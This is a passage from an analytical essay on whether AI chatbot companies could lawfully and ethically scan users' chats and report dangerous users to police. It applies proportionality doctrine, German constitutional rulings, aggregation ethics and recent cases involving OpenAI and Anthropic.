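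The judges here focused on the size of the interference, whereas the lower courts in the 2006 case adjusted the required probability to the size of the threat. The judges listed features that make an analysis more or less intrusive, and the table compares some of them with the chat scanner.

| Feature | Less intrusive | More intrusive | Chat scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | A small amount from narrowly defined sources | Large amounts, including data on uninvolved people | Private conversations of every user |
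| Starting point | A known person or fact | An open search for statistical patterns | No prior suspicion |
| Output | Dangerous places | An assessment of how dangerous a named person is | Named users |
| Method | Simple matching in a fixed number of steps | Complex or self-learning software that is hard to check | Possibly a language model |
| Errors | Safeguards that find and correct them | Error-prone technology without such safeguards | 99% of flags wrong before review |

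The scanner is towards the intrusive end on every row. However, the Federal Constitutional Court regards an automatic check as less severe if it takes seconds and has no consequences for people who do not match. That applies to more than 99.8% of the chatbot's users, provided the company does not keep their chats. For the roughly 10,000 innocent people whom the scanner flags, the risk of a follow-up investigation makes the interference more severe.

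The judges also allowed lawmakers to do without the danger threshold if they restrict the data and methods so tightly that the interference becomes substantially less severe. Ii therefore depends on how the scanner is designed, which the formula alone doesn't show. For example, a law could limit the scanner to chats that contain passages from known attack manuals, and forbid it to rate users' personalities or combine their chats with other data. If a court then considered the interference moderate instead of serious, the minimum reliability in the earlier calculation would fall from ½ to ¼. The company would face a weaker requirement of proof, but the narrower scanner would miss planners who write in their own words.

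Neither ruling banned the technique. In 2006 the judges upheld the state law on a narrower reading, and in 2023 they struck down Hamburg's precautionary power but let Hesse keep its own until the end of September, under strict conditions. Hesse's police needed facts suggesting that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime, and grounds to expect similar crimes that would endanger life, limb or the security of the state. They also had to justify each search in writing, and they could not use data from the most intrusive forms of surveillance, such as bugging homes.

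The German thresholds bind the state rather than private companies. They contain no percentages, so two judges may disagree about what probability is "sufficient". But they require separate answers about how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, what facts support that estimate and how intrusive the measure is. When these are combined into a single score, a strong answer to one question can obscure a weak answer to another.

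### Whether privacy and safety have a common measure

Some critics reject balancing regardless of the numbers, because they think privacy and safety have no common measure. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that there are no rational standards for weighing, so it happens "either arbitrarily or unreflectively". The legal scholar Bernhard Schlink thought balancing ultimately depended on subjective evaluations. In 1988 Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court compared the task to judging whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy.

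Alexy answers with a case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*. The magazine had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks, and the magazine complained that this violated its freedom of expression. An insult and a sum of money can't be measured in the same unit, yet the Federal Constitutional Court compared their effects on the two rights. It considered the damages a serious interference with expression because they might deter the magazine from publishing such satire. "Born murderer" was at most a moderate attack on the officer, because the magazine had made the same kind of joke about many people, including the federal president, whom it called a "born citizen". The damages for that insult were therefore disproportionate. Calling a severely disabled man a "cripple" was humiliating and a serious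 violation, so the damages for it could stand.

According to Alexy, judges compare the insult with the money indirectly, by assessing how important each effect is from the point of view of the constitution. This requires only a shared point of view and a rough scale. People will disagree about what matters most under the constitution, but anyone who denies that a common point of view is possible must also deny that people can argue rationally about constitutional rights at all. The legal scholars Matthias Klatt, Moritz Meister and Niels Petersen have also defended balancing against the charge that the values being balanced have no common measure. People often rank options that share no unit, as when someone turns down a better-paid job to stay near an ill parent.

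This answers the claim that comparison is impossible, since nearly everyone would agree that a printed warning burdens a tobacco company less than smoking harms its customers. But it does not show that every comparison has one right answer. In the scanner case, two reasonable judges could accept the same facts and constitution and still disagree about whether a serious loss of privacy outweighs a plausible but unproven gain in safety. Alexy's scale allows for such disagreement, since he accepts that ties occur. But with grades this coarse, whether a case counts as a tie may depend on where the judge draws the line between moderate and serious.

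Stavros Tsakyrakis's 2009 article *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* argues that balancing distracts judges from moral questions. On this view, courts that balance look for a precision that human rights disputes do not allow, when they should be discussing what is right and wrong in the case. Applied to the scanner, the objection would be that a judge who multiplies 4 by 2 has not explained why it is wrong to search the private thoughts of someone who has done nothing suspicious.

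Möller (2012), in *Proportionality*, replies that critics often mistake one author's theory, or one bad judgment, for the principle itself. Finding Robert Nozick's theory of justice unconvincing is no reason to give up the idea of justice, and critics of proportionality likewise have to defeat its best version. Möller also points out that the test requires moral argument before any weighing begins. In *Smith and Grady v United Kingdom*, about the ban on gay people in the British armed forces, the European Court of Human Rights did not count disapproval of homosexuality as a reason for the ban. Möller considers such a goal illegitimate and thinks it should be excluded before balancing, however many people share it.

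Möller is right that a badly reasoned judgment does not refute the test. But his standard is hard for critics to meet, because a defender can always say that a court that ignored a moral question was not applying the best version. Tsakyrakis's complaint is more useful as a criticism of particular judgments than of the test itself. Alexy himself says that the formula contributes nothing directly to justifying the grades and that judges have to argue for them separately. When a judge calls the scan a serious interference, her reasons for that grade should include the moral argument, for example that people tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else and that the company searches them without any cause. If she gives no such reasons, Tsakyrakis's criticism applies to her judgment.

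## Whether the number of people affected should count

Alexy's weight formula leaves out the number of people a measure affects. A risk regulator would instead use aggregation, adding up different people's gains and losses into one total. The two methods can give different results for the chat scanner, which intrudes slightly on a great many people and prevents a very large loss for a few.

Suppose most of the attacks the scan stops would have killed nobody, and it saves ten lives a year. Philosophers disagree about how to compare those lives with the privacy of 10 million users, particularly about whether small losses to many people can ever add up to something as bad as a death.

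### Adding up everything

Cost-benefit analysis uses full aggregation. Saving ten lives among 10 million users is saving one life per million. If each person saved would have lived another 40 years, or about 21 million minutes, the scan adds an average of about 21 minutes of life per user. A regulator using this method would approve the scan if the average loss of privacy over the year, including the harm to people the scanner wrongly flags, is less bad than losing 21 minutes of life.

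The number of users makes no difference here as long as planners make up the same share of them. With twice as many users there are twice as many intrusions, but the scan also saves twice as many lives. A smaller share of planners lowers the gain per user, which falls to about two minutes if there are 10 planners among the 10 million users instead of 100.

Cost-benefit analysis takes everyone's interests into account, but it can sacrifice one person to spare others something trivial. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives the standard example, in which we can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare some number of other people a mild headache. If well-being simply adds up, we should let Ann die when enough other people would be spared a headache. Critics object, as *So severe and close restraint* recounts, that this violates the separateness of persons. Ann gains nothing when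 other people are spared headaches, so nobody can justify the choice to her.

### Rights as limits on the total

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. On this view, the state may not violate one person's right even to prevent several similar violations. Ferreres Comella borrows an example from the legal scholar Francisco Urbina, in which the police could torture one person to find a terrorist cell and save two others from torture. A side constraint forbids the police from torturing that person. Alexy has suggested giving absolute rights infinite weight in his formula, but in this example there would be two infinite weights on one side and one on the other, so a judge would still have to ask whether the two people should prevail.

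Courts do not treat privacy as a side constraint, which would forbid the company to scan no matter how many lives that would save. Their approach is closer to Dworkin's view, which allows restrictions for especially urgent goals. The number of lives at stake could then help decide whether a goal is urgent enough.

Nozick saw that risk is a problem for his theory. If any chance of a wrongful search violated a user's rights, the company could not scan, and the police could hardly investigate anyone. If only a certainty of wrongful search did so, the company could impose almost any risk. Nozick considered a cut-off based on severity multiplied by probability. The regulator uses the same formula, but Nozick's cut-off applies to each person separately, without adding up the results.

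### Comparing people one at a time

Some philosophers refuse to add up harms to different people. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* (Lawlor, 2006) describes the best-known case, in which we have enough of a drug to save either five people who each need a fifth of it or David, who needs all of it. John Taurek would toss a coin, because each of the six stands to lose only their own life. In *Should the numbers count?*, Taurek (1977) wrote that "suffering is not additive in this way", since many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine.

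Taurek also argued from what people may do for themselves. He claimed that if a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, it cannot be true that the rest of us ought to save the stranger. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, asks whether some difference between that man and us blocks the inference. An obvious candidate is that the arm is his. A regulator deciding about the scanner has no such reason to favour anyone.

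T. M. Scanlon's contractualism also compares people one at a time, but it gives priority to whoever has the strongest complaint. An act is right only if a principle that nobody could reasonably reject permits it. In an example from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable. (Not everyone shares the intuition. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes the passage and doubts that it matches commonly held convictions.)

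A theory built on individual complaints mostly supports using the scanner, rather than protecting users from it. The strongest complaint against scanning comes from someone whose home the police wrongly search, but someone who is murdered because there was no scan has a stronger one. That would still be true if the scan saved one life a year instead of ten, or if it covered the whole of Europe. The method prevents many trivial complaints from outweighing a grave one, but it sets no limit on how many people the state may watch to save one life.

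Ferreres Comella's example of a demonstration near a hospital has the same structure. The government may move the demonstration if traffic might delay an ambulance, even though moving it restricts thousands of people's right of assembly and nobody is certain to die. He explains this result by the greater abstract weight of life compared with assembly. But he also thinks numbers may matter when judges assess how intense a restriction is, so in his view the weight formula can take them into account indirectly.

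### Adding only the serious claims

Voorhoeve (2015) defends a compromise in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*. He imagines a health manager who must choose between saving one young adult's life and preventing some number of cases of paraplegia, and then between saving a life and preventing some number of mild headaches. In his view, preventing enough cases of paraplegia should take priority over saving the life, but preventing any number of headaches should not.

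In an online survey of 532 people, 64% gave this pair of answers, 31% would save the life in both cases, and 4% would help the larger group in both cases if it were large enough. The respondents were mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, and Voorhoeve accepts that they are probably unrepresentative even of philosophers.

Voorhoeve decides which claims count by asking what a person could do if the choice were hers and she favoured herself as much as morality allows. She may use her own resources to avoid paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, so paraplegia counts against a death, but she may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so a headache does not. Taurek relied on the same permission in the case of the arm, but Voorhoeve uses it to decide which claims to add up.

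A user probably could not insist on avoiding a brief automatic scan if she knew that a stranger would die as a result. If so, even ten million such claims would not count against a death. She might be entitled to refuse if saving the stranger meant that she would be investigated by the police and lose her job. Under limited aggregation, the scanner's errors therefore matter more than the scanning. If the company sends every flag straight to the police, about 1,000 innocent people come under suspicion for each life saved. If the harm to each of them is serious enough to count, their combined claims might outweigh the life. If reviewers remove 95% of the wrong flags, the number of innocent people under suspicion falls to 50 for each life saved.

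However, limited aggregation can give inconsistent answers, because adding the same benefit to both policies can change which one it favors. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least 30% as strong as the strongest claim on the other side. One policy saves a person from paralysis (strength 40), and another saves 20 people from ruinous police searches (strength 15 each). The searches count, because 15 is more than 30% of 40, and the second policy wins by 300 to 40. Now suppose that each policy would also save one life (strength 100). The searches no longer count, because 15 is less than 30% of 100, and the first policy wins by 140 to 100.

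Mann's *The relevance view* defends Voorhoeve's approach against Patrick Tomlin's charge that it violates plausible consistency constraints. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* answers a related dilemma from Joe Horton. Even if these replies succeed, a regulator should be wary of letting a company present the scanner as part of a package with other life-saving measures, because doing so could change whose claims count.

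Voorhoeve's cases also differ from this one. For simplicity, he considers only public action against naturally occurring harms, and he assumes that the outcome of each decision is known. The company does not know what its scan will achieve, and it would cause some of the harms itself.

### Before and after the event

Before the scan starts, nobody knows who will gain and who will lose. Philosophers disagree about whether to justify a policy by people's prospects at that point (ex ante) or by what eventually happens to them (ex post). Johann Frick defends the ex ante approach in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), and Rüger sets out his main example. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines:

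- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of none.
- Vaccine 3 protects 999,000 children completely, but is useless for 1,000 children whom we can already identify.

Judged by its outcome, vaccine 2 is worse than vaccine 1, because about 1,000 children will die and each of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick prefers vaccine 2 because we would choose it for a single child. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, vaccine 1 gives her 8 and vaccine 2 gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. This is true for every child, so we can tell each of them that we chose what was best for her. If we chose vaccine 3, we could not say that to the 1,000 identified children. Scanlon originally judged principles by their outcomes, but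 he has since changed his position and credits Frick's work.

The table shows how this reasoning applies to the scanner, assuming that the ten people the scan saves are themselves users and that one in 10,000 wrong flags leads to a search.

| What happens to an innocent user during the year | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| The scanner processes her chats | Certain |
| An employee reads them after a wrong flag | 1 in 1,000 |
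| The police wrongly search her home | 1 in 10 million |
| The scan saves her life | 1 in 1 million |

The scan is ten times as likely to save her life as to lead to a wrongful search of her. Ignoring any harm from the automatic scan itself and from the searches, her prospects improve unless having an employee read her chats is as bad as losing two weeks of life. If she would accept that trade, and everyone else is in her position, the company can justify the scan to each user without adding up benefits and harms across users.

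But the two weeks are the regulator's 21 minutes multiplied by 1,000. When everyone faces the same odds, adding up the effects on everyone and asking what is best for each person give the same answer. Partly for this reason, Rüger argues that Frick's theory implicitly appeals to aggregation.

In practice, users do not face the same odds. A crime novelist might have a 50% chance of a wrong flag. If having her chats read is as bad as losing 42 minutes of life, the scan would make her prospects worse. A potential victim who never uses the chatbot gets the protection without any risk of a wrong flag.

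On the ex ante view, spreading a benefit thinly also weakens the case for it. Suppose the money for the scanner could instead protect 20 people who have received credible threats and each have a one in four chance of being murdered. Protecting them would save five lives rather than the scanner's ten, but each of them has a far stronger claim than a user whose risk falls by one in a million. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses the tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He finds that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many such cases but perhaps not all.

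Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante view makes too much depend on ignorance. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. We must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving those hostages permanently disfigured, at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists would save her. If the boxes are opaque, every hostage's prospects are better if the villain shoots at the ordinary box (25/26 × 10, or about 9.62) than if he shoots at the others (about 9.52). On the ex ante view, we should therefore let one person die merely because we cannot see who it is.

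A company that has not checked whether its scanner performs worse on teenagers or on people who write in Turkish could exploit this by saying that, as far as it knows, every user faces the same risk. Frick allows this kind of excuse only if finding out would take more resources than anyone could justifiably expect us to spend. Testing a scanner on different groups takes few resources, so the excuse would rarely apply.

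The ex post view avoids the problem of the opaque boxes but raises another. If the worst outcome for any individual always decided the matter, much of ordinary life would be hard to justify, because someone will die on the roads this year and some court will convict an innocent person. Ferreres Comella answers that we keep the criminal justice system because abolishing it would be worse, reduce errors as far as we can, and often think that the people we wrongly convict deserve compensation. A company that scans could also compensate people who lose a job or an account over a wrong flag.

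Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others. This right gives way only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage, so a better average outcome is not enough. The novelist could object to a scanner that repeatedly flags her, even if users as a whole are safer. She would have less reason to object if the company learned from the first wrong flag and stopped reading her drafts.

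Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, compares two acts that are equally likely to kill someone. One is firing a revolver at a person when one of its six chambers is loaded. The other is destroying a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. Zameska argues that contractualists should destroy the box rather than fire the revolver, because we owe justification only to people who exist, and the person facing the revolver certainly exists while the person in the box may not.

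If that is right, a company with no evidence that anyone is planning violence should give priority to the users it will certainly flag over victims who may not exist. That resembles the German requirement of specific facts before a mass search. But this reasoning would not help users once there are 100 planners, because there would then almost certainly be real victims, even though nobody knows their names.

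### Whose liberty and whose security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people said that governments had to strike a new balance between liberty and security. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron examined that claim in *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance*, which opens the collection *Civil Rights and Security* (Dyzenhaus, 2017). He first states the claim as precisely as he can. On this view, each level of liberty carries a level of risk, and people settle on the highest risk they will tolerate. If the attacks show that their present liberty is riskier than they thought, they have to accept less liberty to bring the risk back down.

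Waldron points out that people could instead fix the least liberty they are willing to accept, so that a greater threat would call for more courage rather than less liberty. The idea of balance does not determine whether they should hold risk or liberty constant.

His point about distribution matters most for the scanner. Talking about "our" liberty and "our" security suggests that everyone gives up a little liberty for some security, when the real proposal may be to trade the liberties of a few for the security of the majority. The search for sleepers in Germany fits this description, since it burdened Muslim men for everyone's safety. A company that reports only the scanner's average effect on users would likewise hide how much of the burden falls on novelists, teenagers or people writing in a language the scanner handles badly.

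However, the people who defend liberty do not always bear the harm that results from protecting it. Colgate University's *How does a country balance its national security with civil liberties* (2022) describes a cartoon about a proposal to give the Chicago police unusual powers. Residents of a violent neighbourhood plead for the measure, while someone from the wealthy suburbs denounces it as a threat to freedom. A court that hears only from users who object to scanning would get a similarly partial picture, because the people whom scanning would save cannot know who they are and are unlikely to appear in court.

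Waldron also objects that reducing liberty usually means giving the state more power, which it can use for other purposes, so people may become safer from terrorists but less safe from their government. Counting winners and losers cannot answer this objection. An assessor of the scanner would have to account for the chance that a later government orders the company to use it to search for protesters.

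### The hijacked aircraft

The German case that deals most directly with numbers concerned a law passed after 2001. Section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone was about to use to destroy human lives, if there was no other way to avert the danger. In January 2003 an armed man had circled over Frankfurt's banking district in a hijacked aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank. (He turned out to be a confused individual acting alone, and he landed without harming anyone.)

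Six people complained that the law allowed the state to kill them if hijackers seized a plane they were on. The Federal Constitutional Court declared the provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006). Passengers on such a plane are already helpless in the hands of the hijackers. The judges held that if the state shot them down, it would also treat them as objects, "killed as a means to save others", and so violate their human dignity, no matter how many people on the ground would survive.

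The judges rejected every argument that the government's defenders made to avoid this conclusion. They called the idea that passengers consent to being shot down when they board a plane an "entirely preposterous fiction". They answered the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway by saying that a life has the same protection however short it may be. They also doubted that anyone could know the passengers were doomed. Pilots had told them that fighter crews can see little of what happens on board and that a hijacker's aims remain largely speculative until the end. The state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but it may use only constitutional means.

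The judges then considered a plane with only attackers on board and applied the ordinary proportionality test. Shooting it down would serve a weighty aim, might work, and could be the only effective means. They also found it proportionate in the final balancing, because the attackers had created the danger and could end it at any time. This matches the law of self-defence, under which, as Ferreres Comella notes, a victim may kill three attackers to save her own life. Responsibility matters there, and the numbers do not. (The provision was void even for such cases, because the federal parliament had no power to pass it.)

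The judges' claim that shooting down the plane would use the passengers as a means is open to question. Shooting it down would save the people on the ground just as well if it carried no passengers, so the passengers' deaths contribute nothing to the rescue. Many philosophers would call those deaths a foreseen side effect. The judges' stronger argument is that the state would deliberately kill innocent people whom it also has a duty to protect, and would decide on its own that their lives should end. In *On the Limits of Proportionality*, Ponomarenko cites the philosophers Mattias Kumm and Alec Walen, who defend a nearly absolute right not to serve as an instrument for others when life or physical integrity is at stake. Ponomarenko points out that Alexy's weight formula contains no such constraint.

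### Why watching more people makes surveillance worse

Less than seven weeks later, the same panel of the court decided the case about the search for sleepers, and this time it did take numbers into account. Like the EU's Court of Justice in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the judges regarded a measure as more intrusive if it covers many people who have given no cause for suspicion.

Ten million small intrusions weigh more than one, yet 300 lives on the ground do not weigh more than 100 in the air. The simplest explanation for this apparent inconsistency is that the cases concern different kinds of right. The guarantee of human dignity is absolute, so judges do not weigh it against other interests, and the number of people affected makes no difference. Privacy can be limited, so judges do have to weigh it, and the number of people affected helps them measure what the public is giving up.

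That explains why courts may count the people affected in surveillance cases, but they still have to count benefits as well as harms. A judge who adds up ten million small intrusions should also add up ten million small gains in safety, because counting only the intrusions biases the comparison in favour of privacy.

Courts have a better reason to care about numbers, one that doesn't require adding up harms to different people. When the state can watch everyone, each person loses more than the secrecy of her own messages. Her doctor, her lawyer and the journalist she might have contacted are watched too, and people who feel watched may speak less freely. The German judges mentioned this effect in the sleeper case. On this view, watching more people makes the intrusion worse for each of them, so even someone who compares people one at a time can consider how many are watched.

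The two explanations lead to different judgments about random scanning. Suppose the company scans only half of its users, chosen at random each day, without telling anyone whether they were chosen. A regulator who adds up intrusions would say that the harm has halved. But users would feel almost as inhibited as before, because they wouldn't know whether the company was scanning their chats that day. If inhibition is what makes mass surveillance serious, random scanning is nearly as bad as scanning everyone, whereas scanning only people who have given specific cause for suspicion is much better.

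This also limits how far the objection applies to a private company. Users can switch to another chatbot more easily than they can leave the country, and a scanner that looks only for attack plans may inhibit them less than police access to all their communications. If every chatbot had to run the scan, users could no longer avoid it by switching.

### When the harm is catastrophic

Waldron quotes a newspaper column that described the rising scale of terrorism. The worst attacks of the 1970s killed about a dozen people, those of the next two decades killed hundreds, and those of 11 September killed thousands. Weapons of mass destruction could kill hundreds of thousands. The columnist concluded that liberals had to realign the balance between security and freedom.

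On Alexy's scale, one person's death already scores the maximum of 4 × 4 = 16, so a million deaths also score 16. In the scanner case, evidence must have a reliability of at least ½ to justify the scan, whether the scan might prevent a stabbing or a pandemic. Using nine grades instead of three would not solve the problem, because any scale with a top grade gives the same score to all harms above some point.

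Removing the top grade creates the opposite problem. Suppose a judge scores the intensity of a single death at 4 and doubles the score each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. A million deaths then score 4 × 2⁶ = 256, and the minimum reliability falls to 8 ÷ (256 × 4), or 1 in 128. If intensity instead rises in direct proportion to the number of deaths, the minimum is 1 in 2 million. Almost any speculation would then justify scanning everyone, as long as the imagined disaster was large enough. For AI, this matters most for restrictions on what a model can do, because much of the argument about them concerns harms on that scale.

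Defenders of strict rights have often left open whether those rights hold in a catastrophe. Nozick declined to say whether side constraints hold when violating them would avert a "catastrophic moral horror". The German judges in the aircraft case did not decide whether people might have to sacrifice their lives to repel an attack aimed at destroying the state and its legal order. They described this possible exception by the kind of attack rather than by the number of deaths, so on their wording an attack that killed a million people but left the state intact would not obviously qualify.

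A court could take the size of a disaster into account while keeping the German minimum of specific facts and a sufficient probability. It could add grades above "serious" for harms that kill thousands or millions, and require a lower probability as the stakes rise. A million possible deaths would then justify a more intrusive measure than one possible death on the same evidence, but could not justify any measure without evidence. Justice Haas's objection would still apply, because a real catastrophe might give no specific warning.

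## Monitoring what users say to AI systems

Chatbot companies already run scanners much like the one in the invented case, and they decide for themselves when to call the police. Bereaved families and a provincial government are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for not calling the police. Anthropic apparently did call them in another case, and a woman who says she used its chatbot as a diary faces a felony charge. A legal duty to report dangerous users would replace the companies' own rules with a public rule that a court could assess with the proportionality test.

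### What the companies scan and report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a policy statement from April, describes how the company checks for signs of danger or misuse. It starts with automated tools, including classifiers, models that reason about a conversation, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Trained reviewers then examine what the tools flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Banned users can appeal.

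OpenAI uses "imminent" more loosely than the word suggests. It calls its criteria flexible because a user may pose such a risk without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. In its 2025 statement *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI wrote only that it "may" refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It also said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It does alert someone else about some users in distress. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a warning, though not the conversation itself, and in April OpenAI was planning a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact.

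Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process, such as a warrant, except in an emergency where providing it without delay may avert imminent physical harm or death. This rule covers requests from governments. It doesn't cover a company contacting the police unprompted, although the company may apply the same standard.

According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company sent 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. Over the same period, governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of chats and 28 emergency requests, up from 75 and 10 in the previous six months. OpenAI disclosed data in only one of the 10 earlier emergencies. These figures exclude the warnings about violence that OpenAI sends on its own initiative, which are the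 ones a duty to report would affect.

There is even less evidence about mistakes. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly 3% of the number of appeals. These figures don't measure how often bans are wrong, because some people who are wrongly banned never appeal and the company judges the appeals itself. They also cover bans of all kinds, of which bans for violence are only a part.

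### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The victims were her mother, her younger brother, five students and an educational assistant. OpenAI acknowledges that it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not tell the police about it, and that she got round the ban by opening a second account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police.

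British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco in September. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, the province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and that the company's leadership refused. The province also claims that one telephone call could have prevented the attack. No court has tested either claim.

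British Columbia joined a large group of plaintiffs. Witnesses to the Tumbler Ridge shooting had announced 30 new suits at the start of September, and the province's premier blamed OpenAI for these because it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that the trial belongs in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). In a separate suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

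On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the shooter's chats, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). They are due to become public on 8 December, except for passages about making weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited British Columbia privacy law in seeking to keep all of them sealed, but the judge noted that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest and that its government opposed the sealing.

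In June, British Columbia's privacy commissioner began investigating a different issue from the one the plaintiffs raise, namely how ChatGPT used personal information and whether that use was appropriate, including whether its responses could influence behaviour. In September the commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents. The company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, The Canadian Press reported on 30 October.

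Once the chats are public, many readers will probably find the warning signs obvious, but they will be reading with knowledge of the attack, which the reviewers in June 2025 did not have. A fairer test would compare the chats with those from the other accounts that OpenAI banned for violent content that month, and count how many looked just as alarming but led to no violence. The failure to call would be hard to excuse if there were five such accounts, but easier to defend if there were 5,000.

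### The arrest in Florida

In September 2026, sheriff's deputies in Lee County, Florida, arrested a 30-year-old woman over messages she had typed to Claude. The details come from the arrest report, as described in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026). On 26 September she allegedly wrote that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office immediately. Early the next morning she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance and that she had bought a gun that day. Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages, and human reviewers decided to alert the police.

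She is charged with making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she told officers she used Claude like a diary. Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) covered it in early October. The case may not be isolated, since Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware report of at least three such conversations reaching the police since August.

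The arrest does not show that Anthropic prevented a shooting, because nobody knows what the woman would have done. Florida's law on written threats covers messages sent in a way that lets another person view them, so a threat in a paper diary would not normally qualify. If a threat typed to a chatbot does qualify, that may be only because the company's staff can read it. The monitoring would then be part of what makes the threat an offence.

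The same rule could have produced both outcomes, although people often present the two cases as opposites, with one company reporting too little and the other too much. The Florida messages named a target, a weapon and a time ("right now"). The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after OpenAI's ban, so whatever the chats contain, the danger would have been hard to call imminent in June 2025.

### Legal basis and aim of a duty to report

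Suppose a parliament passes a law requiring chatbot companies to tell the police about users who pose a serious danger to others. Preventing violence is a legitimate aim, but the law should define it narrowly, because a scanner built to find attackers could just as easily find people who buy drugs or plan an illegal protest.

A duty to report what a company already knows is much lighter than a duty to search. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, but does not require them to look for it. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they become aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening somebody's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen (Article 18), but rules out any general obligation to monitor users (Article 8). Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is debatable.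 For violence in general, AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) describes American chatbot companies as having no clear duty to report. The entry concerns a May 2026 Wall Street Journal article about OpenAI employees who had raised alarms over threats the company had not reported.

If the duty doesn't require companies to search, a company could avoid it by scanning less. A duty to search closes that gap, but the law then requires an interference with every user's privacy, which the state has to justify.

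Legal basis also matters to companies that report voluntarily. The US Stored Communications Act forbids certain providers from disclosing the content of users' communications. It has an exception for emergencies involving danger of death or serious physical injury, and OpenAI (2026) uses nearly the same words in its rules on government requests. If the Act covers chatbots, American companies may not be free to adopt a much lower threshold than "emergency" unless Congress changes the law. Judge Corley's order leaves open whether the Act covers ChatGPT. She found that OpenAI had not shown that it does, but she did not rule that it does not.

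The law must also be clear enough for people to foresee how it affects them. OpenAI's flexible criteria may be sensible for a reviewer, but if a statute required companies to report anyone who seemed dangerous, users would have to guess which statements might lead the police to visit them.

### Would reporting prevent attacks?

The suitability step requires only that a measure contribute to its aim, and a duty to report would very likely do so. A ban alone can fail, as it did in the Tumbler Ridge case, where the attacker opened another account. A ban may even make matters worse by moving a dangerous person to a service with no record of her.

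A report to the police helps only if they can act on it. In the best-known American case on the duty to warn, a student told a psychologist at the University of California in 1969 that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her. The Supreme Court of California held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. British Columbia will face a similar difficulty over its claim about one telephone call, because it will need evidence of what the RCMP would have done with a warning eight months before the attack.

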